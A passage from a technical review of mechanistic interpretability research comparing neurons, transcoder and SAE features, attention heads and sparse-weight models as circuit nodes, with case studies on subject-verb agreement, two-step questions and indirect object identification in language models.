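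Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates a feature for "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Changing the planned word changed the words that led up to it. A component-level circuit can show where in the model such a plan affects the output, but a researcher would have to guess what the plan is before testing for it.

### What training costs

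Drawing a feature circuit for a model requires dictionaries trained for that model. Marks and colleagues list this large one-time training effort as a limitation. They needed 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a tiny model with six layers.

Cross-layer transcoders are more expensive for the same number of features, because each feature has a separate direction for every layer it writes to. They have roughly half as many times more decoder parameters than ordinary transcoders as the model has layers, which is about 13 times more for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training cost for two open models in hours on a single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI:

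| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

They also found that cross-layer transcoders perform as well as ordinary ones or better for the same training cost, because they need fewer features.

Other researchers can reuse a dictionary once it exists, as Hanna and Ameisen did with existing transcoders for all five of their models. With a dictionary available, computing a graph takes little compute, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of active features. Understanding the graph still takes considerable time, because someone has to work out what its features respond to.

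## The case for single neurons

Researchers can use neurons as nodes without training a dictionary. The neurons' contributions sum exactly to the MLP layer's output, so a circuit of neurons has no error nodes. Researchers can also read neurons at any stage of a model's training without extra work. Most circuit researchers still passed over them, partly because neurons looked polysemantic and partly because neuron circuits looked far too large. On the agreement benchmark, the neuron circuits that Marks and colleagues built were many times larger than their feature circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that Marks and colleagues measured neurons in the wrong place.

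### Hidden units and output coordinates

Marks and colleagues counted each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, but each coordinate is a weighted sum of the layer's hidden units. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Arora and colleagues studied, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and a single active hidden unit generally changes nearly all of them. A circuit made of output coordinates may therefore need thousands of nodes to capture one unit's effect.

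Arora and colleagues suggest that the hidden units do better because, unlike the stream's coordinates, they form a privileged basis. In a privileged basis, the architecture singles out the axes, which encourages a network to align its representations with individual units.

To test this, Arora and colleagues scored the nodes for each of the benchmark's four sentence structures on 300 pairs of prompts, using the integrated gradients method of Marks and colleagues. They kept the highest-scoring nodes, fixed the others at their average values, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, and the ratio was similar in Gemma 2 2B. SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons.

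### Relevance patching

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they scored the nodes. Relevance patching (RelP), which they and another group developed at about the same time, scores a node $v$ as

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the altered one, and $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. This is ordinary attribution patching, except that the gradient comes from a replacement model. The replacement model gives the same output as the original on this prompt but treats some quantities as constants when computing gradients. It freezes the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, as attribution graphs do, and follows two further rules:

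- **Nonlinearity.** Llama uses the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
- **Products.** Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, RelP halves the gradient.

The rule for nonlinearities avoids a type of error that occurs with ordinary gradients. SiLU's gradient is zero near $x = -1.28$, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives a contribution of zero, even though the output there is about −0.28. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ constant at 0.22, which gives −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, the actual output.

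The rule for products is necessary because Llama's MLP layers are gated. Each neuron computes two numbers from the stream, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$. Suppose $g = 2$ and $u = 3$. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.28 for $g$ and 5.28 for $u$, which add up to twice the activation. Without the halving, every path through a gated layer would be counted twice.

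With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement benchmark, matching SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten that Arora and colleagues used for integrated gradients. It only selects the nodes, and faithfulness is tested on the original model, so the replacement model's simplifications cannot inflate the scores. However, the circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the attention heads keep running as usual.

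RelP seems to help mainly with fine-grained nodes. On the MIB benchmark, where the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and ordinary edge attribution patching had the same average error on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.08.

### A two-step question

Arora and colleagues then tested whether neurons can reveal intermediate steps, as learned features do. Lindsey and colleagues had used a cross-layer transcoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found features for Texas that linked Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues gave 50 such questions to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

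RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched the features in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked the model's top prediction. Steering five of the groups changed the prediction in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons led the model to name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group never changed the top prediction, so the test doesn't support that label.

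Rescaling the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions in the dataset. This supports the idea that the model first finds the state and then its capital.

The six groups are still weaker evidence than they look. The researchers knew which groups to look for, and they set aside 234 of the 257 neurons. They had also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons may be irrelevant to any particular question, but the researchers excluded them by hand.

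### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons are already good nodes, a transcoder might use much of its capacity to relearn them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

They compared what each feature reads and writes with what each neuron reads and writes. A gated neuron reads two directions, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. When its activation is large and positive, it responds mostly to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and when its activation is large and negative, mostly to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They counted a feature as a match if the cosine similarity between its directions and those of a single neuron exceeded a threshold for both reading and writing. The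 threshold was 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and unrelated directions in so many dimensions have cosines near 0.)

Matched features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active more than ten times as often as unmatched ones. The table shows average shares for five of the transcoders at a threshold of 0.7.

| Transcoder for | Matched share of dictionary, later half of layers | Matched share of active features, earlier half | Matched share of active features, later half |
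|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

The share of matched features in later layers exceeded half for 7 of the 13 transcoders. In attribution graphs, with a threshold of 0.6, matched features made up about 40% or more of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers and at most 33% in the first third. So neurons could replace many learned nodes near the output but fewer near the input, where Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect neurons are more polysemantic.

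A feature and a neuron that match can still differ. When their directions have a cosine of 0.7, only about half of the feature direction's squared length lies along the neuron's direction. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, matched features were also active about a third as often as their neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran three tests on the unmatched features, mostly in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

- **Retraining.** They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 256,000 features, about 20,400 features recurred in both, and 12,600 of these matched neurons.
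- **Local accuracy.** They compared how the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's output respond to small changes in the input. The whole transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to the layer. Matched features alone did equally well, but unmatched ones reached only about 0.05.
- **Movement during training.** Matched features ended up far from their random starting directions, whereas unmatched ones often stayed close to theirs.

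These results suggest that many unmatched features are accidents of training, but they depend on the type of transcoder. The first and third results come from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active at each token. In the other type, where each feature has its own threshold, about 67,000 features recurred and only about 13,000 features matched neurons, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features matched no neuron. Most of the features in use in one such transcoder also moved away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

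A test on addition in Llama 3.1 8B raises a similar doubt. Other researchers had traced much of the model's addition ability to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same subspace, of which 63 closely matched those neurons and 24 did not. Ablating the 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so they called these features artefacts. But ablating the 63 alone lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, and ablating all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. The 24 features evidently matter once the others are gone, a redundancy that ablating each group separately cannot reveal.

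### Training a model to have small circuits

Neurons in ordinary models may still mix concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of adding a dictionary to it. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with no limit on the number of nonzero weights and gradually tightened it, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

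When most of a model's weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. The stream's axes are also no longer arbitrary, because rotating them would fill the weight matrices with nonzero numbers. Gao and colleagues could therefore use single stream coordinates as nodes, along with neurons and individual dimensions of attention heads, with each edge being one nonzero weight.

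They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when every other node's activation was held at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Ablating these circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

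The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks of either type, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quotation mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure. To decide how many brackets close a list, one head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. A longer list should dilute the average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

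Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero weights made a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, but they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In preliminary work, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. Each map works like a sparse autoencoder, so this approach reintroduces learned nodes.

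### Small circuits can still be hard to understand

Arora and colleagues showed that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits, but this does not show that people can understand them equally well. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit still has too many nodes for a person to interpret easily. They also needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, and the neurons involved can change from prompt to prompt.

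Their study of addition shows how automatic descriptions of neurons can mislead. For each possible last digit of a sum, they found at least one neuron whose influence on the answer reliably distinguished sums ending in that digit. The descriptions, which summarise what activates a neuron on ordinary text, mostly missed this, so someone reading the circuit with them would not see how the model adds. For example, the description of the best neuron for sums ending in 1 is about the word "and" before lists.

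Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and features more directly. They showed a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which of the two units another passage activated. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages were the ones that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse when the passages covered each unit's whole range of activity. They also looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder feature that best detected a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

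Strong activations may matter most for the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a linear correction to each layer's output. The resulting models matched the original's predictions better than models with transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Some of the extra detail that transcoders capture may therefore be irrelevant to what the model does. However, these models rely on a trained correction as well as the original neurons. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active nodes per token, neurons also carried a smaller share of the influence from the prompt's tokens to the output than the features of Gemma's transcoders did. More of the influence passed through error nodes, which in the neuron graphs represent the omitted neurons.

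The prompt "Translation of the word 'красное':", for which Gemma 3 4B predicts "red", shows what features can add. Three neurons in layer 22 respond to the Russian word. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". A transcoder has a feature that responds specifically to "red", and the direction it writes is roughly

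$$0.68\,n_1 + 0.38\,n_2 + 0.15\,n_3 + 0.09\,n_4$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the directions that the first two neurons write, and $n_3$ and $n_4$ belong to two more neurons that respond weakly to the prompt. The combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for $n_1$ alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents "red" in this way, but a person reading the circuit would need several polysemantic neurons to express what one feature makes plain.

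## The case for mixing kinds of node

A study does not have to settle which kind of node is best in general. Mueller and colleagues argue in their survey that the best node depends on what the study is for, and they compare kinds of node on four criteria:

- **Sparsity:** the explanation uses as little of the model's computation as possible.
- **Generality:** it holds for the widest range of inputs.
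- **Selectivity:** it covers the behaviour in question and as little else as possible.
- **Faithfulness:** it stays true to the original model.

Finer nodes tend to do better on sparsity and selectivity, and coarser nodes on generality. But a very coarse node can be general and still explain nothing. For instance, everything the model computes passes through the residual stream, so if an experimenter replaces the whole stream after some layer with its values from another prompt, the model produces the output for that other prompt.

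What a study is for adds further requirements, which lead Mueller and colleagues to recommend different nodes for different goals.

| Goal | What matters besides sparsity, generality and selectivity | Suggested nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour | Faithfulness, and whether people can understand the nodes | Learned features and other single directions |
| Test a hypothesis about the mechanism | Whether interventions change the output as the hypothesis predicts | Subspaces of several dimensions, found by distributed alignment search (DAS) |
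| Locate or edit a behaviour | How well the edited model does the task | Neurons, heads or whole layers |

The criteria have held up better than some of the recommendations. The survey prefers learned features to neurons for explanation partly because Marks and colleagues needed fewer of them, but Arora and colleagues later closed most of that gap by measuring neurons in a different place. The survey also notes that the parts of a model where a behaviour seems to be located are not always the best parts to edit. Few studies measure selectivity. Most assume that a sparse and faithful circuit will also be selective, which Mueller and colleagues say needs more testing.

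### What a graph leaves in the background

The survey mostly matches one kind of node to each study, but different parts of the same circuit can also need different levels of detail. Many published circuits already combine several kinds of unit, but only some kinds appear as nodes. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification uses attention heads as nodes while the MLP layers still run, Arora and colleagues' circuits use neurons as nodes while the heads still run, and attribution graphs include the heads only in their edges.

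A circuit graph does not explain the parts of a model that its nodes leave out, which either run in the background or become part of an edge. In attribution graphs, these parts are the dictionary's errors and the computation that determines where each head attends.

### Error nodes

An error node represents $\epsilon$, the part of an activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Its edges to later features are computed the same way as a feature's edges, with $\epsilon$ in place of the feature's activation times the direction it writes.

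Error nodes differ from feature nodes in their incoming edges. A feature's activation comes from earlier nodes through fixed weights, so its edges show what caused it. Researchers get the error $\epsilon$ by subtraction after running the original model, so they have no formula for how earlier features produce it. In an attribution graph, an error node therefore has no incoming edges, and any path traced backwards from the output stops at one. The graph might show that an error at layer 9 raised the logit of "Austin" by 1.5, but not what the error represents or which words in the prompt led to it. One error node may also combine many unrelated things, because it contains everything the dictionary missed at that point.

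Leaving error nodes out of a circuit can raise or lower its faithfulness. Suppose the whole model scores 5 on some task and the fully ablated model scores 1. A circuit of features scores 2.6 with the errors ablated and 4.2 with the errors running. All the features in the dictionary together, without the errors, score 3.

| Treatment of the errors | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate them | (2.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) | 0.4 |
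| Let them run without counting them as nodes | (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) | 0.8 |
| Ablate them, and compare the circuit with the complete dictionary | (2.6 − 1) / (3 − 1) | 0.8 |

The features are the same in every row. In the second row, they get credit for what the errors contribute, and in the third, their score is a share of the performance of something weaker than the model. The first row is the strictest test, but it can be too strict, because removing the errors may push the model into a state it never normally reaches. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream errors, their models broke down. Reporting the score both with and without the errors avoids having to choose one.

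The errors account for a substantial share of the influence in published graphs. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", error nodes and pruned features together supplied 13% of the input to the important nodes in the largest graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew, and 30% in the default graph. These shares apply to a single step and compound along a path. If 13% of the input were unexplained at every step, only about 66% (0.87³) of the influence over three steps would come through named nodes.

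### Why a head attended where it did

Because attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, researchers can divide an edge among the heads that carry it. If a single layer of attention connects two features on different tokens, each head contributes

$$f_s\; \alpha^h\, (e_t \cdot W_{OV}^h\, d_s)$$

where $f_s$ is the source feature's activation, $\alpha^h$ is the head's attention weight, $d_s$ is the direction that the source writes, and $e_t$ is the direction that the target reads. An edge of 1.8 might consist of 1.2 from one head, 0.9 from another and −0.3 from a third. If the route passes through attention in several layers, each contribution belongs to a sequence of heads.

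This shows which heads moved the information, but not why they attended to the source token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore both parts. They assign edges to heads, and they trace each head's attention score to pairs of features. The score is the dot product of a query and a key before the head rescales its scores into weights. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the stream vectors at the two positions, it equals

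$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m^{(i)} f_n^{(j)}\, \frac{(W_Q d_m) \cdot (W_K d_n)}{\sqrt{d}} + \cdots$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys, and the dots stand for terms that involve constants and errors. Each term in the sum belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position. If a feature for "a capital comes next" has strength 2, a feature for "this is a state" has strength 3, and their weight is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The contribution disappears if either feature is inactive, so no edge from a single feature could represent it.

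How much attention a token gets depends on its score relative to the scores of other tokens. With two tokens to choose from, a score of 3 against 0 gives the first token 95% of the attention, and 3 against 3 gives it half. An explanation of why a head attended to "Texas" therefore has to cover why the head did not attend to other tokens instead.

The number of pairs is also a problem. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features at each token, so one score from one head could involve about 55,000 pairs.

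### Making attention sparse

The alternative is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components can influence a single edge between features. They therefore fine-tuned existing models to use far fewer links between tokens.

Their method places a gate on every attention weight. The gate from position $i$ to position $j$ is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero, which blocks all information, while a small weight would still let some through. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while aiming to keep the model's prediction loss below a target. It puts more emphasis on closing gates when the loss is under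 the target, and on accuracy when the loss is above it.

After this training, GPT-2 small used only 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In attribution graphs, the sparse attention accounted for 90% of the attribution with 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. Draye and colleagues also found smaller component-level circuits, which explained 90% of a model's preference for the right answer with up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

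These circuits belong to the fine-tuned model. Draye and colleagues included a training term that keeps its predictions close to the original model's, but two models can make the same predictions with different heads. A small circuit in the sparse model shows that a few links are enough for the behaviour, but not that the original model relied on those links.

### An agreement circuit with neurons and a head

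In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use both neurons and an attention head as explicit nodes. They study subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons.

They built the circuit as follows:

1. Ablate and patch every head at the last token of the prompt. Head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7) had by far the largest effect, with a score of 67%, compared with 14% for the next head.
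2. Score the neurons with relevance patching, and add a few neurons that write along directions for number found by DAS. This gave 21 candidates.
3. Remove the neuron whose loss affects the circuit least, and repeat. Three neurons went, leaving 18.

| Part of the circuit | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons, layers 1 to 12 | Subject ("key" or "keys") | Respond to plural nouns and strengthen the signal for number |
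| L13H7 | Last token before the verb | Carries the number to where the model predicts the verb |
| 3 neurons, layer 14 | Last token before the verb | Promote the correct verb form |
| 5 neurons, layers 14 and 15 | Last token before the verb | Work against the correct verb form |

Yao and colleagues measured the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.48. Ablating the circuit reduced this gap to 0.76, a loss of 78%, which they call necessity. They also replaced the circuit's activations with those from the sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. A complete switch would have moved the gap to −3.48. It moved to −2.29, 83% of the way, which they call sufficiency. Unlike the test for faithfulness, the test for sufficiency leaves everything outside the circuit running normally.

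For comparison, they intervened on the same head together with all of the roughly 115,000 neurons at the two positions in the layers they considered. This gave a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%, so the 18 neurons account for nearly as much as the full layers.

The circuit also works on sentences that were not used to find it. On 80 examples based on Wikipedia text, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. But sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb preceded the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the prediction end may work only directly after a noun phrase.

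Yao and colleagues describe several of their decisions as judgement calls and do not claim that the circuit is complete. It leaves out head L15H2 and neurons at the preposition, which also carry information about number. It also leaves out the first MLP layer, because ablating that layer at the subject severely damaged the model's predictions. They think the layer may create the signal for number that the circuit then carries.

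### Why one head and eighteen neurons

A head can be a suitable node for routing because, in this task, it needs to move only one fact, whether the subject is singular or plural. Yao and colleagues tested whether they needed to divide L13H7, a head that writes a value with 256 dimensions. Using DAS, they found a single direction in that space whose necessity and sufficiency were both about 71%, compared with 67% and 68% for the whole head. Ablating or patching the other 255 dimensions barely affected agreement. Dividing the head therefore adds little to an explanation of agreement, although the other dimensions may matter for other tasks.

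That result does not prove that the model uses this exact direction. The misleading direction in the earlier toy network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, would pass the same test. That network's activation was $(x, 0, x)$, and its output was twice the second number plus the third. If the base has $x = 1$ and the source has $x = 5$, swapping everything except the misleading direction gives $(3, -2, 5)$. The output is then 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1, the same as before the swap. The test on the remaining dimensions cannot rule out a dormant pathway, so the evidence for the head as a whole is stronger than the evidence for the direction.

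An MLP layer is harder to use as a single node because its neurons can have opposing effects. In layer 14, three of the circuit's neurons promote the correct verb and one opposes it, and a node for the whole layer would show only the net effect. When Yao and colleagues ablated all five opposing neurons in layers 14 and 15, the gap between the right and wrong verbs grew by 25%.

One can also directly check what the neurons before the head do. A neuron in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that are not nouns. The other nine show the same pattern. Knowing only that the layer matters would not reveal that these neurons activate on plural nouns and stay near zero on singular ones.

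The circuit's development during training gives another reason to treat the head as one replaceable part. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the number signal, and L13H7 took over later, though the model's accuracy hardly changed. But of the 21 neurons at the subject that Yao and colleagues needed to reach half of the effect at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the leading head changed in six. The role of carrying number forward therefore seems less tied to a particular head than one would think from its label.

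The circuit does not explain why L13H7 attends to "key" instead of the nearer noun "cabinet", which is the difficult part of the task. The relevance patching that selected the neurons holds attention weights fixed, so it does not measure a neuron's influence on which tokens the head attends to. The known roles of the 18 neurons concern grammatical number, which cannot identify the subject when both nouns are singular. Tracing the head's attention score to pairs of features is one way to fill this gap.

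### Comparing unequal edges

The main objection to mixed graphs is that an edge from a neuron and an edge from a head may not be comparable. In an attribution graph, each edge is a contribution to the input of one feature, so two edges of weight 2 into different features need not matter equally to the output.

Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring edges through their effect on agreement. For a neuron $n$ before a head $h$, the strength of the connection is

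$$\text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\ \text{block } h)$$

Researchers patch a neuron before an attention head, then patch it again while preventing the change from passing through the head. The difference between the two results is the part of the neuron's effect that travels through the head. For a neuron after the head, they patch the head, then repeat the patch with the neuron restored to its original value, and again take the difference. Both measures are shares of the same behaviour, so they are on a common scale.

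Even on a common scale, nodes of different sizes are not equivalent. Suppose a head's output is $\min(n_1 + n_2, 1)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the activations of two neurons, both 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. When the subject is plural, setting either neuron to 0 leaves the head's output at 1, so neither neuron appears to be connected to the head. Patching the head itself changes the output completely. A graph of individual effects would therefore show an important head with no causes, although the two neurons jointly determine its output. Patching both neurons together would reveal the connection.

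Ranking nodes individually also favours large ones, since splitting a node divides its effect among the pieces. An error node may therefore rank above every feature even if it supplies only a small part of the input.

Counting nodes is an equally unreliable way to judge which explanation is simpler. Yao and colleagues' circuit has 19 nodes and Arora and colleagues' circuits have roughly 200 neurons, but one of the 19 nodes is a head with 256 dimensions, and Yao and colleagues searched only some layers and token positions. The MIB benchmark does not resolve this either, because it has one track for circuits of architectural components and another for comparing kinds of node. Mueller and colleagues suggest that future work should combine them.

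## Does a finer circuit change the explanation? The indirect object identification task

Wang and colleagues used 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In their explanation, the heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Other researchers have since studied the same task in the same model using nodes smaller than a head: learned features, directions computed from labelled prompts, and components of the weights.

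A finer circuit can change the explanation by replacing one of the steps with a rule that gives a different answer on some prompts, or by adding a fact that the steps leave unspecified. A circuit that only gives the same heads new names does not change the explanation.

### What the position signal is

The biggest gap in the original account concerned the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John". These heads carry one signal for the identity of the repeated name and a stronger one for its position, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model encodes that position. It could use the name's distance from the start of the text, the distance between its two occurrences, or whether the name came first or second.

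Kissane and colleagues looked for the answer in layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads that supply the signal. They rewrote layer 5's attention output as SAE features plus an error term, then ablated the features one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features are active there on at least one prompt, but only three had an average effect of more than 0.2 on the logit difference. The same three stood out when they changed only the values that the S-inhibition heads read.

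All three features respond to a repeated word that was next to "and" the first time it appeared. Two respond if the word came before "and" and matter on prompts that begin "When John and Mary". The third responds if the word came after "and" and matters on prompts that begin "When Mary and John". Kissane and colleagues therefore proposed that the position signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

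They tested the proposal without using any SAE. They ran the model on altered prompts, saved the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", and patched them into runs on the original prompts. One set of altered prompts had different names and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The other sets changed only the word "and". The table shows how much of the logit difference survived, where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero and 100% is the normal result.

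| Change to the prompt | Logit difference that survived |
|---|---|
| New names and two kinds of filler, same side of "and" | 93% |
| "and" becomes "plus" | 68% |
| "and" becomes "with" | 47% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | 44% |
| "and" becomes a comma | 35% |
| "and" becomes "besides" | 33% |
| "and" becomes "including" | 29% |

The first row makes it unlikely that the signal is a distance, since the filler changed every distance. The other rows make it unlikely that the signal is just the order of the names, which stayed the same. But these results don't fully support Kissane and colleagues' claim that the signal depends only on which side of "and" a name is on. Some of the logit difference remained after every replacement, and the most remained with "plus", which can join two names much as "and" does. Part of the remainder may be the layers' typical output, which any patch restores and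 zero ablation removes. The model may also respond to joining words more generally, as one feature in layer 3 responds to "or" as well as "and".

The SAE features in this study suggested that the word "and" might matter, and the decisive test of that idea used whole attention layers as nodes. Researchers could have run the same patches in 2022, so the features were useful because nobody had thought to test "and".

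Kissane and colleagues could not extend the analysis to the whole circuit. Replacing an attention output with its SAE reconstruction hardly changed the logit difference in layers 1 to 6, but lowered it noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. In layers 9 to 11, the reconstructions raised it but also distorted the model's other predictions. The S-inhibition heads and name movers are all in layers 7 to 11, so these SAEs cannot describe the output of the heads that carry out the last two steps. The researchers suspect that the later layers need features for particular names, which are rare in the training text and so hard for an SAE to learn.

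### Discarding one name or choosing the other

The 2022 circuit uses one rule for both orders of the names. Ge and colleagues traced the model's answers to two prompts, one beginning "When Mary and John" and the other "When John and Mary", and found different features for each order. In both prompts, John gives the bag and the answer is "Mary".

Their graph uses SAE features for the attention outputs and transcoder features for the MLP layers. They prune it by scoring each feature with gradients, much as attribution patching does. Ordinary attribution scores every feature before discarding the weak ones. Their method, hierarchical attribution, discards weak features during the backward pass, so earlier features get no credit for influence that passes through them. Suppose feature A contributes 3 to the answer through feature B and 1 through feature C. If C is discarded, ordinary attribution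 still gives A a score of 4, whereas hierarchical attribution gives it 3. On 20 prompts, graphs pruned with hierarchical attribution preserved more of the answer's logit than graphs of the same size pruned with ordinary attribution.

The features they found matched the known classes of heads. Features that move a name to the end of the prompt came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, for example, and induction features came from heads 5.5 and 6.9. The two prompts also shared several early features, such as those for "John", "and" and a token that follows "John". They differed in how the name movers find "Mary":

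- **When "John" comes first,** a feature marks "Mary" as a name that follows "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature for "and", the word that followed the first "John". This information reaches the end of the prompt, where the name movers look for the name after "and".
- **When "Mary" comes first,** she does not follow "and". A different feature marks her as a person who is likely to be important in the text, and the name movers look for that feature instead.

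Kissane and colleagues examined the same choice by breaking down the attention score that name mover 9.9 gives to the second name in the prompt. They followed one path, from the layer 5 attention output through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of 9.9, and asked which pairs of features determine the score. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs explained 62% of the variation in the scores on this path, and all the terms involving SAE errors explained only about 15%.

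The eight pairs raised the score of the second name, "Mary", when "John" came first, but lowered the score of the second name, "John", when "Mary" came first. So the S-inhibition heads appear to discard the repeated name only when "Mary" comes first, and partly to promote the right name when "John" comes first.

The two studies agree about the prompts that begin with "John". For prompts that begin with "Mary", Ge and colleagues say the name movers look for "Mary", while Kissane and colleagues find that the heads avoid "John". These accounts are compatible, because Kissane and colleagues measured only the second name's score and followed one of many paths. Neither study intervened on the features to check how attention divides between the names. Ge and colleagues also left SAE errors out of their graphs, and they acknowledge that analysing particular prompts may not generalise.

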